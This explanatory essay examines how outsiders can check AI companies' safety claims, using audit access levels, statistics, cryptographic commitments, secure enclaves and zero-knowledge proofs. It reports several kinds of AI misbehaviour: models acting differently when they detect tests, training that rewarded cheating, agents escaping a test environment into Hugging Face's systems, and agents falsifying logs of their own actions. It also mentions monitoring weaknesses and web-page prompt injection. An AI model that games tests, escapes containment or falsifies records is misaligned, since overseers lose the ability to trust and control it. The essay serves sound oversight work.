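This is the 95% upper limit, meaning that a model with a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and dividing 3 by the number of trials is known as the rule of three. Drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

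So 3,000 answers without a failure are just enough to support the claim. The test is demanding, because a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed limit, would pass only 22% of the time. One failure in 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16%, which neither supports the claim nor refutes it. Seven failures would count against it, since a model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail at least that often in only about 3% of such tests.

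The requests have to be independent. If the outsider sends 30 questions 100 times each, she has tested only 30 questions, and the upper limit on the share of questions the model handles badly is about 10%. Someone also has to recognise harmful answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the person or program marking the answers catches only half of the harmful ones, the upper limit from independent requests doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

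Even with perfect marking, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real requests come from people trying to get round the safeguards, and the model gives in to one in five of them but never fails on anything else. The real rate of harmful answers is then

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%,

or twice what the company claims. An outsider who sent 3,000 ordinary questions would see no failures at all. To choose realistic questions, she needs to know what people actually ask, and the company's records of that contain its customers' private messages.

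Sending more questions doesn't help if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The latest *International AI Safety Report*, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. For such a model, three million answers without a failure would show only how it behaves in tests. An evaluator could make the test harder to recognise, for instance by modelling it on real conversations. With access to the model's internal workings, she could also look for signs that it had recognised the test.

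### What training rewarded

When a model has been caught cheating on tasks, its developer may say that training did not reward cheating. Outsiders can't settle this by questioning the model. Cheating now doesn't refute the claim, because the model may have learned to cheat from text on the internet, or by extending a habit that seemed innocent when training rewarded it. Good behaviour now doesn't confirm the claim either, because later training may have suppressed the cheating.

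The evidence is in the records of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer (often a program or another model) grades the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An investigator would need the attempts, their scores and the scorer's rules. In July 2026 METR published a list of what outside investigators need after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the list included running classifiers over the training data to measure how often similar behaviour occurred there.

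Reading a sample of training attempts would not be enough to rule out cheating. If training involved ten million attempts and an investigator read 3,000 at random without finding any cheating, there could still be up to about 10,000 cases, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Searching every attempt with a classifier is better, but the most important cases are those the scorer missed, and the classifier may miss them too.

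Finding rewarded cheating in the records would refute the claim but would not show that those cases caused the later behaviour. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Doing this with a leading model would be very expensive, and a smaller model might respond differently.

The company's claim that "training did not reward cheating" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody intended to reward cheating, which is a claim about the staff's intentions, or that the scorer never gave a high mark to an attempt that involved cheating, which is a claim about records. Only the second meaning helps someone who wants to know what the model learned.

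### No incidents in internal use

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks using software tools.) The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Until then, OpenAI's staff could have said in good faith that nothing of the kind had happened. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in and had already contacted the FBI. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, no outside victim has records of it.

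To check a claim that no such incident occurred, an outsider needs the company's logs for the whole period and staff who can explain them. In its July list, METR asked for complete transcripts or the environments the agents worked in, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. It said a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

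In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies should give assurances about how they develop and use even their unreleased models, though they needn't share everything, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. That June, METR published specific technical questions that a developer could answer about the risks of its models. Answering these questions gives outsiders less access than sharing logs would, so readers have to trust the answers.

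OpenAI gave outside researchers an unusual amount of material after the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data still lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

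The logs were not wholly reliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, the agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect the tools that record it as carefully as they protect critical security systems. A company's monitoring can also miss things that the logs record correctly. METR's staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and later, with a Redwood researcher, three weeks testing OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

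"We found no incident" is much easier to support than "no incident occurred". To check the first claim, an outsider needs to know what the company looked for, where it looked, and how well its monitoring works. To check the second, the outsider also needs to know that the logs are complete and that no person or machine has altered them.

### Questions, internals and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into three forms. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights and the numbers it computes while producing an answer, so the auditor can try stronger attacks, study how the model works and train it further (fine-tuning). Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as documentation, code,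 data and the company's own test results. As of early 2024, auditors of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives direct evidence about the particular system being audited and auditors can easily repeat the tests. The table shows what each form of access adds for the four claims.

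| Claim | Requests and answers only | The model's internals and fine-tuning | Documents, records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Rerun the test, if the protocol is public | Little more | Learn which checkpoint and settings the company used, and which runs it left out |
| Harmful answers below 1 in 1,000 | Put a limit on the rate for chosen questions | Search for worst cases and for signs that the model recognises tests | Compare the test questions with real requests |
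| Training did not reward the behaviour | See whether the model behaves this way now | See how easily further training brings the behaviour back | Search the training attempts and their scores |
| No such incident in internal use | Almost nothing | See whether the model would do it in a similar setting | Search the logs and question staff |

Readers of an evaluation need to know what kinds of access the evaluator had, but reports often omit this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. Thirteen gave no information about access and resources, and none covered them comprehensively. Seventeen gave no information about how the company chose the evaluators or who paid them. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

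Evaluators sometimes have reasons not to disclose their access. In a 2026 online discussion, *Model access for third-parties*, one participant suggested that an organisation known to have special access becomes a target for hackers, and that other organisations will press the AI company for the same access. Others were unconvinced, since a company can easily refuse a request. They worried more that evaluators might be unable to say publicly that a company's safeguards were blocking their work.

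### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, meant to show readers how confident to be in an auditor's conclusions. A list of what the auditor saw doesn't show this.

- **Level 1 (limited):** over a few weeks or months, auditors test one system through its programming interface, with some safeguards switched off, and take most of what the company tells them on trust.
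- **Level 2 (moderate):** over several months, auditors get partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs and interviews with staff, and repeat some of the company's own tests.
- **Level 3 (high):** over several years, auditors have full access to every model and the authority to examine anything that concerns them.
- **Level 4 (very high):** several independent teams monitor the company continuously, inspect it at short notice, and look for deliberate deception.

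Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best that current practice achieved, and thought that level 2 would be possible by mid-year and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

A level 1 auditor could check the benchmark score and put an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. At level 2, she could also confirm that the model she tested is the one on sale. If training often rewarded cheating, a sample of training logs would probably reveal it, but the sample could miss rare cases. Brundage and colleagues say that a level 2 audit can't detect long-running concealment or problems in systems the auditors didn't sample. Checking a claim that no incident occurred anywhere in a company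 therefore requires at least level 3.

They also warn that an accurate audit can mislead if, for example, it correctly finds that a company's main product is well controlled but leaves a riskier internal model unexamined. METR's investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. The researchers saw far more records than a level 1 audit requires, but they had only six days and studied one incident rather than the whole company.

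### Reasons for giving less

Companies commonly justify limits on access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026, *Don't Trust the Process*). Each reason justifies limits on some kinds of access better than others.

Each organisation with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another place to attack. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year and later probed its public systems. The key was for models already released to the public, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Losing a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous. Companies are vulnerable too, and Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading developers that have had research secrets stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices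 it monitors, which reduces the risk while still allowing access.

Trade secrets are the strongest reason for withholding training records. The tasks a company trains its models on and the way it scores them help make one model better than another, and a rival could copy them. Companies therefore have more reason to protect evidence about what training rewarded than most other evidence. They can still let an evaluator read confidential material without letting her publish it. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version. METR paraphrased some of the others.

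Audits also take up staff time. OpenAI's staff had to collect data and answer METR's questions while still investigating the break-in. If ten organisations each asked for that much help, the same few engineers would probably have to provide it. This is a fair reason to limit the number of deep investigations, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a test protocol the company has already written.

An evaluator who spends months inside one company also learns things its rivals would like to know, and she may later work for one of them or audit it. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. These would protect the company's secrets and discourage auditors from going easy on a company they hope to join, but they could make auditing less attractive to the few people who know enough to do it.

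A company with a good reason to refuse access can make a weaker claim instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this as a rule for NeurIPS papers. Authors would normally publish what readers need to check a safety claim, or show it to reviewers in confidence if publication would be dangerous. If they couldn't do even that, they could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

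A company that won't share its internal logs could, for example, replace "no such incident occurred" with "our monitoring covered four-fifths of internal agent use between March and June and flagged no such incident". An evaluator could test the monitoring without reading all the logs, and readers would know that a fifth of the use was not monitored.

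## Can a claim be checked without handing over the model?

A company with good reason to withhold its evidence can sometimes let a third party check it instead. American scientists did this in the 1990s during a dispute about air pollution.

In the mid-1970s Harvard researchers began following 8,111 adults in six American cities. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The difference was associated with fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a death rate 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these two studies when it set new limits on fine particles.

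Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted to see the data. Some critics suspected that the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the records.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent check. The institute gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make and sell motor vehicles and engines, so both sides of the dispute funded it. Its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose the people who would see the data. It first appointed a panel of nine experts, excluding anyone who had worked on the studies. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the research. Thirteen teams applied to do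 the work. The panel checked them for conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers or research meant to advance a position on the new limits, and chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 all parties signed an agreement on access to the records. Krewski's team would keep them in a dedicated secure computing facility, show them to nobody outside the agreement, and return or destroy every copy at the end. The original researchers supplied their data and explained their methods. They could comment on the plan and publish a response to the results, but took no part in the analysis. The institute promised to describe all the methods and results publicly, and presented the plan for public comment before the main work began.

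The team first audited a sample of the records against the original data and found a few errors, which made no material difference. It then repeated the calculations and got a 28% difference in death rates for the Six Cities study, where Harvard had reported 26%, and 18% instead of 17% for the Cancer Society study. It couldn't audit the pollution measurements behind the Cancer Society study, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

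Krewski's team then tested whether the findings held up under other reasonable methods. Most made little difference, but the link with fine particles weakened when the team adjusted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, the link also weakened substantially, though it did not disappear, when the team accounted for the general fall in particle levels over the years. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. Rerunning Harvard's own calculations would not have revealed any of this.

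The public never saw the records, but readers knew who had seen them, how the institute had chosen those people, and that they had been free to publish unwelcome results. The check took more than three years from Harvard's request, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. It also depended on Harvard's consent, although Harvard was under heavy pressure to give it.

### When the government demanded public data

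In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule that would have given such a check much less weight. *Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science* would have required the agency to ensure that the data behind studies pivotal to a new regulation were "publicly available in a manner sufficient for independent validation". The proposal followed years of complaints about "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* traces that charge against the Six Cities study to its researchers' refusal to release participants' health data, and notes that the findings were costly to operators of fossil-fuel power plants.

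Taken literally, the proposal would have ruled out the Six Cities study, although an independent team had already audited its data and reproduced its results. It would also have ruled out other health research that relies on private medical records. In a comment letter on the UCLA School of Law website, critics argued that existing rules on drinking water and pesticides were based on science the proposal would exclude.

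The EPA softened the rule before issuing it in January 2021. The final version, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), would have given "greater consideration" to studies whose data were available for independent validation, and let the agency's head exempt some studies. It dropped the word "publicly" from the data requirement, so an arrangement like the Health Effects Institute's might have satisfied it.

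The rule never took effect. The Environmental Defense Fund and others sued, and on 27 January a federal judge in Montana held that the EPA had used a power that covers only its internal procedures to make a rule that would determine outcomes. E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* reports that the EPA asked him to scrap the rule after the change of president, and he did on 1 February. He ruled only that the EPA lacked the authority, so the case did not settle how much weight an agency should give to evidence that the public can't see.

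The proposal equated evidence that independent people can check with evidence that anyone can download. A regulator would make the same mistake by ignoring a test of an AI model because the model's weights were private. Companies could benefit from such a rule, since it would also exclude damaging findings by external evaluators with confidential access.

### Both sides have something to hide

In the Six Cities case, only the people being checked had secrets. When outsiders test an AI model, the tester often has some too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P* stand for what each side wants to keep private and *R* for what each side requires from the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem exists when both overlaps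 contain something:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

The company wants to keep its weights and training data private, for commercial and security reasons, but the evaluator needs some access to them. The evaluator also wants to hide her test questions, because a company that saw them could train its next model on them, and she may want to hide her scoring method too. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the case of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently outside it. They suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. Leaking questions about cyberattacks could also be dangerous in itself.

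The company wants to be sure that the evaluator keeps to the agreed rules, and the easiest way is to watch what she sends, even though it may have no wish to read her questions. If she uses the company's own service, it can record everything she sends. Some companies offer to keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot confirm that they keep none. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

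Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to letting evaluators hide their methods from the company. The first is that evaluators need scrutiny too, and secrecy makes this harder. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accrediting body could assess evaluators, and that evaluators could keep secret only what is sensitive. The second is that companies know their models best and can help. After an early test by the group now called METR, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the group find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could give evaluators more information instead of watching them, although the evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows.

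A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets, run the test and report the result. This requires no new technology. As Brundage and colleagues note, companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms. But an AI company would have to give up some control, and at present it can refuse if it dislikes the conditions. Having evaluators work inside the company protects its secrets but usually not the evaluators'.

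Cryptographers and chip makers offer ways to reduce how much each side has to trust an intermediary, including commitments, sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Sealing a plan before the test

Galileo's anagram about Saturn was an early commitment, a way to fix a claim without revealing it. It wasn't very secure, since the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out a solution about two moons of Mars. A modern commitment uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 gives a fingerprint 64 characters long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

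A company could use a commitment to test a model as follows.

1. It writes down the test it will run, the settings, the scoring rule and the result that would count as failure.
2. It adds a long random number to this plan. Without the number, someone could guess likely plans, compute their fingerprints and see which one matched.
3. It publishes the fingerprint of the plan and the fingerprint of the model's weights.
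4. It runs the test, then publishes the plan and the random number.
5. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of the plan and compare it with the one published before the test.

A match proves that the company had written that exact plan when it published the fingerprint, and so did not adjust the pass mark afterwards. The company can keep the weights secret and, if a dispute arises, give a copy to an investigator, who checks that the copy's fingerprint matches the published one.

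A commitment doesn't prove that the company ran the test, that it reported the result honestly, or that customers are using the model with the published fingerprint. A host that rounds the weights to save money gets a different fingerprint, even if the answers hardly change. A company could also publish fingerprints of 27 plans and reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, a registry could number the commitments and require companies to open every one by a certain date, which would make the method similar to drug trial registration.

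The cost is very small. Fingerprinting a model of 700 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second takes

700 / 1 = 700 seconds,

or about 12 minutes. Security researchers have long published fingerprints of their reports on unrepaired software flaws, so that they can show later when they knew of them. Hugging Face displays SHA-256 fingerprints for the large files it hosts, which lets users of an open-weight model confirm that they have the right copy. Evaluators can use the method as well. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing tests on dangerous subjects with fingerprints in place of the correct answers, so that a developer could mark its model without receiving an answer key. This works badly for short answers, which people can guess and fingerprint for themselves.

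System cards for closed models don't usually include a fingerprint of the weights. Companies could add one without revealing anything useful to a rival, but outsiders would still need a way to connect the fingerprint to the model that answers their questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler first step, in which the company gives each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about the model. Customers would then have to trust the company to use the identifiers honestly.

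### A private test inside a sealed computer

The second method runs the company's model on the evaluator's questions in a secure enclave, a part of a computer's hardware that encrypts its memory and isolates the program running in it. Nobody can look inside while the program runs, including the company, the evaluator and the machine's owner.

Before the test, the company and the evaluator agree on a program that will ask the model the questions, grade the answers and release only a score. The enclave loads the program, computes its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built into the hardware. The signed statement is called an attestation. Each side checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. The company then sends encrypted weights, the evaluator sends encrypted questions, and the enclave decrypts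 both inside its protected memory. When the test ends, it releases the score and erases the rest.

If the hardware is sound, the attestation proves that the agreed program produced the score. The program can also report the fingerprint of the weights, which ties the score to a particular checkpoint. The evaluator learns nothing else about the model, and the company doesn't see the questions. But the attestation doesn't show that the questions were good or that the company sells the checkpoint it sent. The company could settle the second point by running its public service in enclaves too. Apple does something similar for privacy. Since 2024, its devices have sent some AI requests to Apple's servers only if the servers can attest that they run software listed in a public log.

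This kind of computing adds only a small delay. Zhu and colleagues (2024), of Phala, a company that sells it, found that it slowed Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and by close to zero for large models and long texts. Phala has an interest in a low figure, but the explanation is plausible. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip, and a large model spends most of its time calculating. Staff time is likely to be a larger burden, because both sides have to agree on the program and inspect it for ways to leak secrets.

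Both sides must also trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and could use them to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI company has if the test runs in its own data centre. Running the test on a neutral party's premises would protect the evaluator better, but the company would have to trust that party with its encrypted weights.

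Andrew Trask, founder of the non-profit OpenMined, and colleagues demonstrated a private test in an enclave in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an early step. The demonstration could run only a benchmark, and although the evaluator could not see the model's weights, she could see its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which many companies treat as a trade secret. An evaluator who wants to study how a model works, or to change her questions in response to its answers, needs a much more flexible program, and each function added to the program is another way information could leak.

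### Proving an answer without showing the weights

The third method, the zero-knowledge proof, replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical she would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

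1/2²⁰ ≈ one in a million.

After 20 correct answers he can be almost certain that the balls differ, and he still doesn't know which is red.

A language model computes its answer through a very long series of additions, multiplications and a few other operations. To prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, the company first commits to the weights. It then runs the model and writes every step as an equation that must hold if the step was done correctly. A mathematical protocol combines these equations and tests them at points that the company can't predict. If the company used different weights or altered a step, the test would almost certainly fail. The company can package the proof as a short file, which a customer can check without seeing the weights.

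The proof shows that the committed model produced that answer to that request. The model usually has to run with rounded numbers, because proving its ordinary arithmetic exactly would take much more computation. The proven model may therefore differ slightly from the one on sale. Answers also depend on random choices. Unless the evaluator fixes these beforehand, a company could run the model many times and prove only the answer it liked best. The proof doesn't show that an answer is correct or harmless, or that the question was fair.

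It is also slow. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported proving a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Without the proof, such a run takes seconds at most. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 3,000 answers needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take

3,000 × 15 minutes = 750 hours,

or about a month on the same equipment, for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

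An evaluator could reduce the work by sampling. The company would publish commitments to all 3,000 answers, and she would then pick 60 at random for it to prove. If the company had replaced 5% of the answers with ones from another model, the chance that her sample missed them all would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

She would have a 95% chance of catching the substitution after 15 hours of proving. She would be much less likely to notice a single altered answer, which could matter if only one answer was harmful.

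Academic researchers have done most of this work so far. Bucknall and colleagues discuss two 2024 papers, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, that apply zero-knowledge proofs to audits of AI models. In both, the company sees the whole audit, including the evaluator's questions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but they worked with image classifiers and recommendation systems, which take far less computing to train than a leading language model. Bucknall and colleagues knew of nobody working on a proof that a company isn't recording the questions an evaluator sends to its service.

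For the near future, sealed hardware looks more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for testing large models, and commitments take little enough computation to use now. All three can only verify things about files or calculations that a company has chosen to submit. They can't show that a file is complete, so they help little with a claim that no incident occurred inside the company. A company could fingerprint its logs every day so that any later changes could be detected. But if an AI agent had falsified an entry before that day's fingerprint was taken, the fingerprint would match the false entry.

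### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

Some results can be checked without access to the system that produced them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. The company said results without such a proof could contain errors.

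A mathematician can check a Lean proof by downloading the file and running Lean on her own computer. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, confirms that every step follows from the previous ones and from accepted axioms. She has to make sure that the file leaves no gaps and adds no axioms of its own, and Lean can list both. She also has to read the theorem as it is stated in Lean, because the file could correctly prove a slightly different one. A specialist can do all this without knowing anything about OpenAI's model.

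The manuscripts are therefore better evidence for their theorems than a system card usually is for its claims. They are weaker evidence about the model, because the proofs would look the same whether OpenAI's model solved 722 of 800 problems (90%) or 722 of 72,200 (1%). They would also look the same whether a mathematician only typed in the problem or spent a week steering the model away from mistakes. OpenAI can state how many attempts there were and what help people gave, but outsiders would have to trust that statement.

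Eight months earlier, Mossel's *The Refutability Gap* (2026) had argued that many claims about AI systems making discoveries do not meet Popper's standard. He makes two familiar complaints, that outsiders can't search the training data and that companies keep changing their models. He adds that researchers seldom publish their full conversations with the model, which would show how much they contributed. He says they also leave out failed attempts and don't compare the result with what they could have done in the same time without AI.

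Mossel thinks no one should accept a discovery as the work of an AI system until the system's training code, architecture, weights, complete training data in searchable form, and every prompt and response that led to the discovery are public. Hardly any company would agree to this. Searching the training data would also be less conclusive than he hopes because, as he admits, a model may have seen a result in another language or formulation, which a search could easily miss.

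Mossel's own examples suggest that outsiders can do a lot with less access. In 2022 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaTensor system had discovered new ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), and Mossel reports that Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found that standard search methods could produce some of them. In 2023 researchers claimed 2.2 million new crystal structures from a system called GNoME, and chemists later argued that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Using the published results and their own expertise, these critics could test whether the results were new or impressive, and they partly refuted the claims. They couldn't test how the systems had arrived at the results.

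Different claims about a discovery therefore need different kinds of access. The proof is enough to check whether a theorem is true. People who know the literature can judge whether it is new, as they do when a human mathematician announces a result. Checking whether the model found it unaided requires the transcripts, and checking how often the model succeeds requires a list of everything it tried. This makes Mossel's demand for the transcripts the most useful of the four for judging the 722 manuscripts. A company might refuse to publish them because a rival could train its own model on the reasoning they contain, but it could still let an intermediary read them and count the attempts and the human hints.

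Mossel partly approves of an earlier project in which researchers at Google DeepMind, with the mathematician Terence Tao, chose 67 research problems in advance and tried a system called AlphaEvolve on them for a limited time. Because the list was fixed, readers could see how many problems the system had not solved. But Mossel objects that the team did not publish its full history of prompts and failures or the total computing used, and that researchers who worked side by side might have passed on hints without noticing. OpenAI could go further with its next mathematical model by publishing the fingerprint of its list of problems before the model starts work, and the list itself afterwards.

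### Checking the records when the code is secret

Most claims about AI models don't come with a proof that a computer can check. For ordinary experiments, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, propose that researchers who won't publish their code at least submit records from running it. They examined papers from five leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision from 2021 to 2025. After several years of growth, the share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025, to about 40% to 50% depending on the conference.

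One proposal describes two checks that don't require access to the model. In the first, authors submit the logs that their software records during training and testing, including curves showing how the model improved, and reviewers compare these with the figures in the paper. Most researchers already keep such logs, so submitting them takes little effort. In the second, authors submit the model's output for each test item and the short program that calculates the score. Reviewers run the program to see whether it gives the published score.

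Hicsonmez and colleagues timed the second check with five experienced reviewers, who took about 5 minutes on a short scoring program and 45 minutes to an hour on a longer one. The conference would publish one of four verdicts with the paper: consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. Authors could ask for an exemption, for instance because their data were private, but would have to justify it.

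An AI company could do the same with a benchmark score. If it published the model's settings and its answer to each of the 500 problems, readers could recompute the 80% and look at the failures. A log of the settings might also have helped someone notice that Anthropic listed the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench. If publishing the answers would be dangerous or spoil the benchmark for later models, the company could give the files to an external evaluator instead.

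Consistent logs don't prove that an experiment was sound, since a model that saw the test questions during training would produce them too. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that someone determined to cheat could also forge the output files. They considered a stronger check, similar to the sealed computer, in which authors upload their code, model and data to a secure independent server that runs everything and writes a report. They thought this would be too expensive and complicated to run in the near future.

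Published code doesn't guarantee much either. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without using the original code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and the rate rose to 85% when the original researchers helped. Direct help made a similar difference for the British laser builders.

Log checking is best at catching honest mistakes, such as a score copied from the wrong run or calculated by the wrong rule, and these are probably more common than fraud. It also makes fraud riskier, because someone who forged 500 answers to match a false average can't later call it a mistake, as they could if they had reported only the average.

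## Who may test a company's model, and on whose terms?

A company can refuse to run its model in a sealed computer or to show anyone its test logs. Outsiders can then reach the model only through the public service, and to use it they have to accept the company's terms, which often forbid the requests that would test a safety claim.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to bypass its safety measures. To check a claim that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 request in 1,000, a tester has to ask for harmful answers, and she learns most from the attempts that get past the safeguards. Her requests look the same to the company's monitoring software as those of any other customer asking how to make a poison. The company can close her account and might in principle sue her.

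### Testing without an invitation

Around the end of 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account, then closed two more that he opened to continue the work.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that companies offer two safe harbours to people who test their models in good faith and follow ordinary rules for reporting what they find. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue these testers. Under the technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal whose account is closed can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer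 a proper appeal to people whose accounts they had closed. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the safe harbour idea.

Several companies already protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' passwords. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* is typical. OpenAI promised not to take legal action under American computer crime or copyright law against people who followed the policy, and it waived any of its terms that would interfere with their work. In return, researchers had to report flaws promptly, test only the systems OpenAI listed, and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release. OpenAI aimed to do so within 90 days but did not promise to.

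These conditions work better for flaws that the company can repair than for disputed safety claims. If a researcher finds that a model often gives advice its maker publicly says it refuses to give, the maker would decide when the public learns of her finding. Longpre and colleagues also complained that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

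OpenAI has since widened what outsiders may report. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes a programme that pays for reports of safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws. An example is text on a web page that takes control of an AI agent and makes it leak its user's data. The programme excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known. It also excludes jailbreaks, although researchers can apply to join private campaigns that OpenAI sometimes runs on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

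A hijacking attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. That is a sensible filter for a company that has to sort through thousands of reports, but it leaves out some serious problems. An attack that works once in ten attempts doesn't qualify, yet someone who tried it ten times would have a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of succeeding at least once. The programme helps OpenAI find problems worth fixing. It does little for someone who wants to check how often the safeguards fail.

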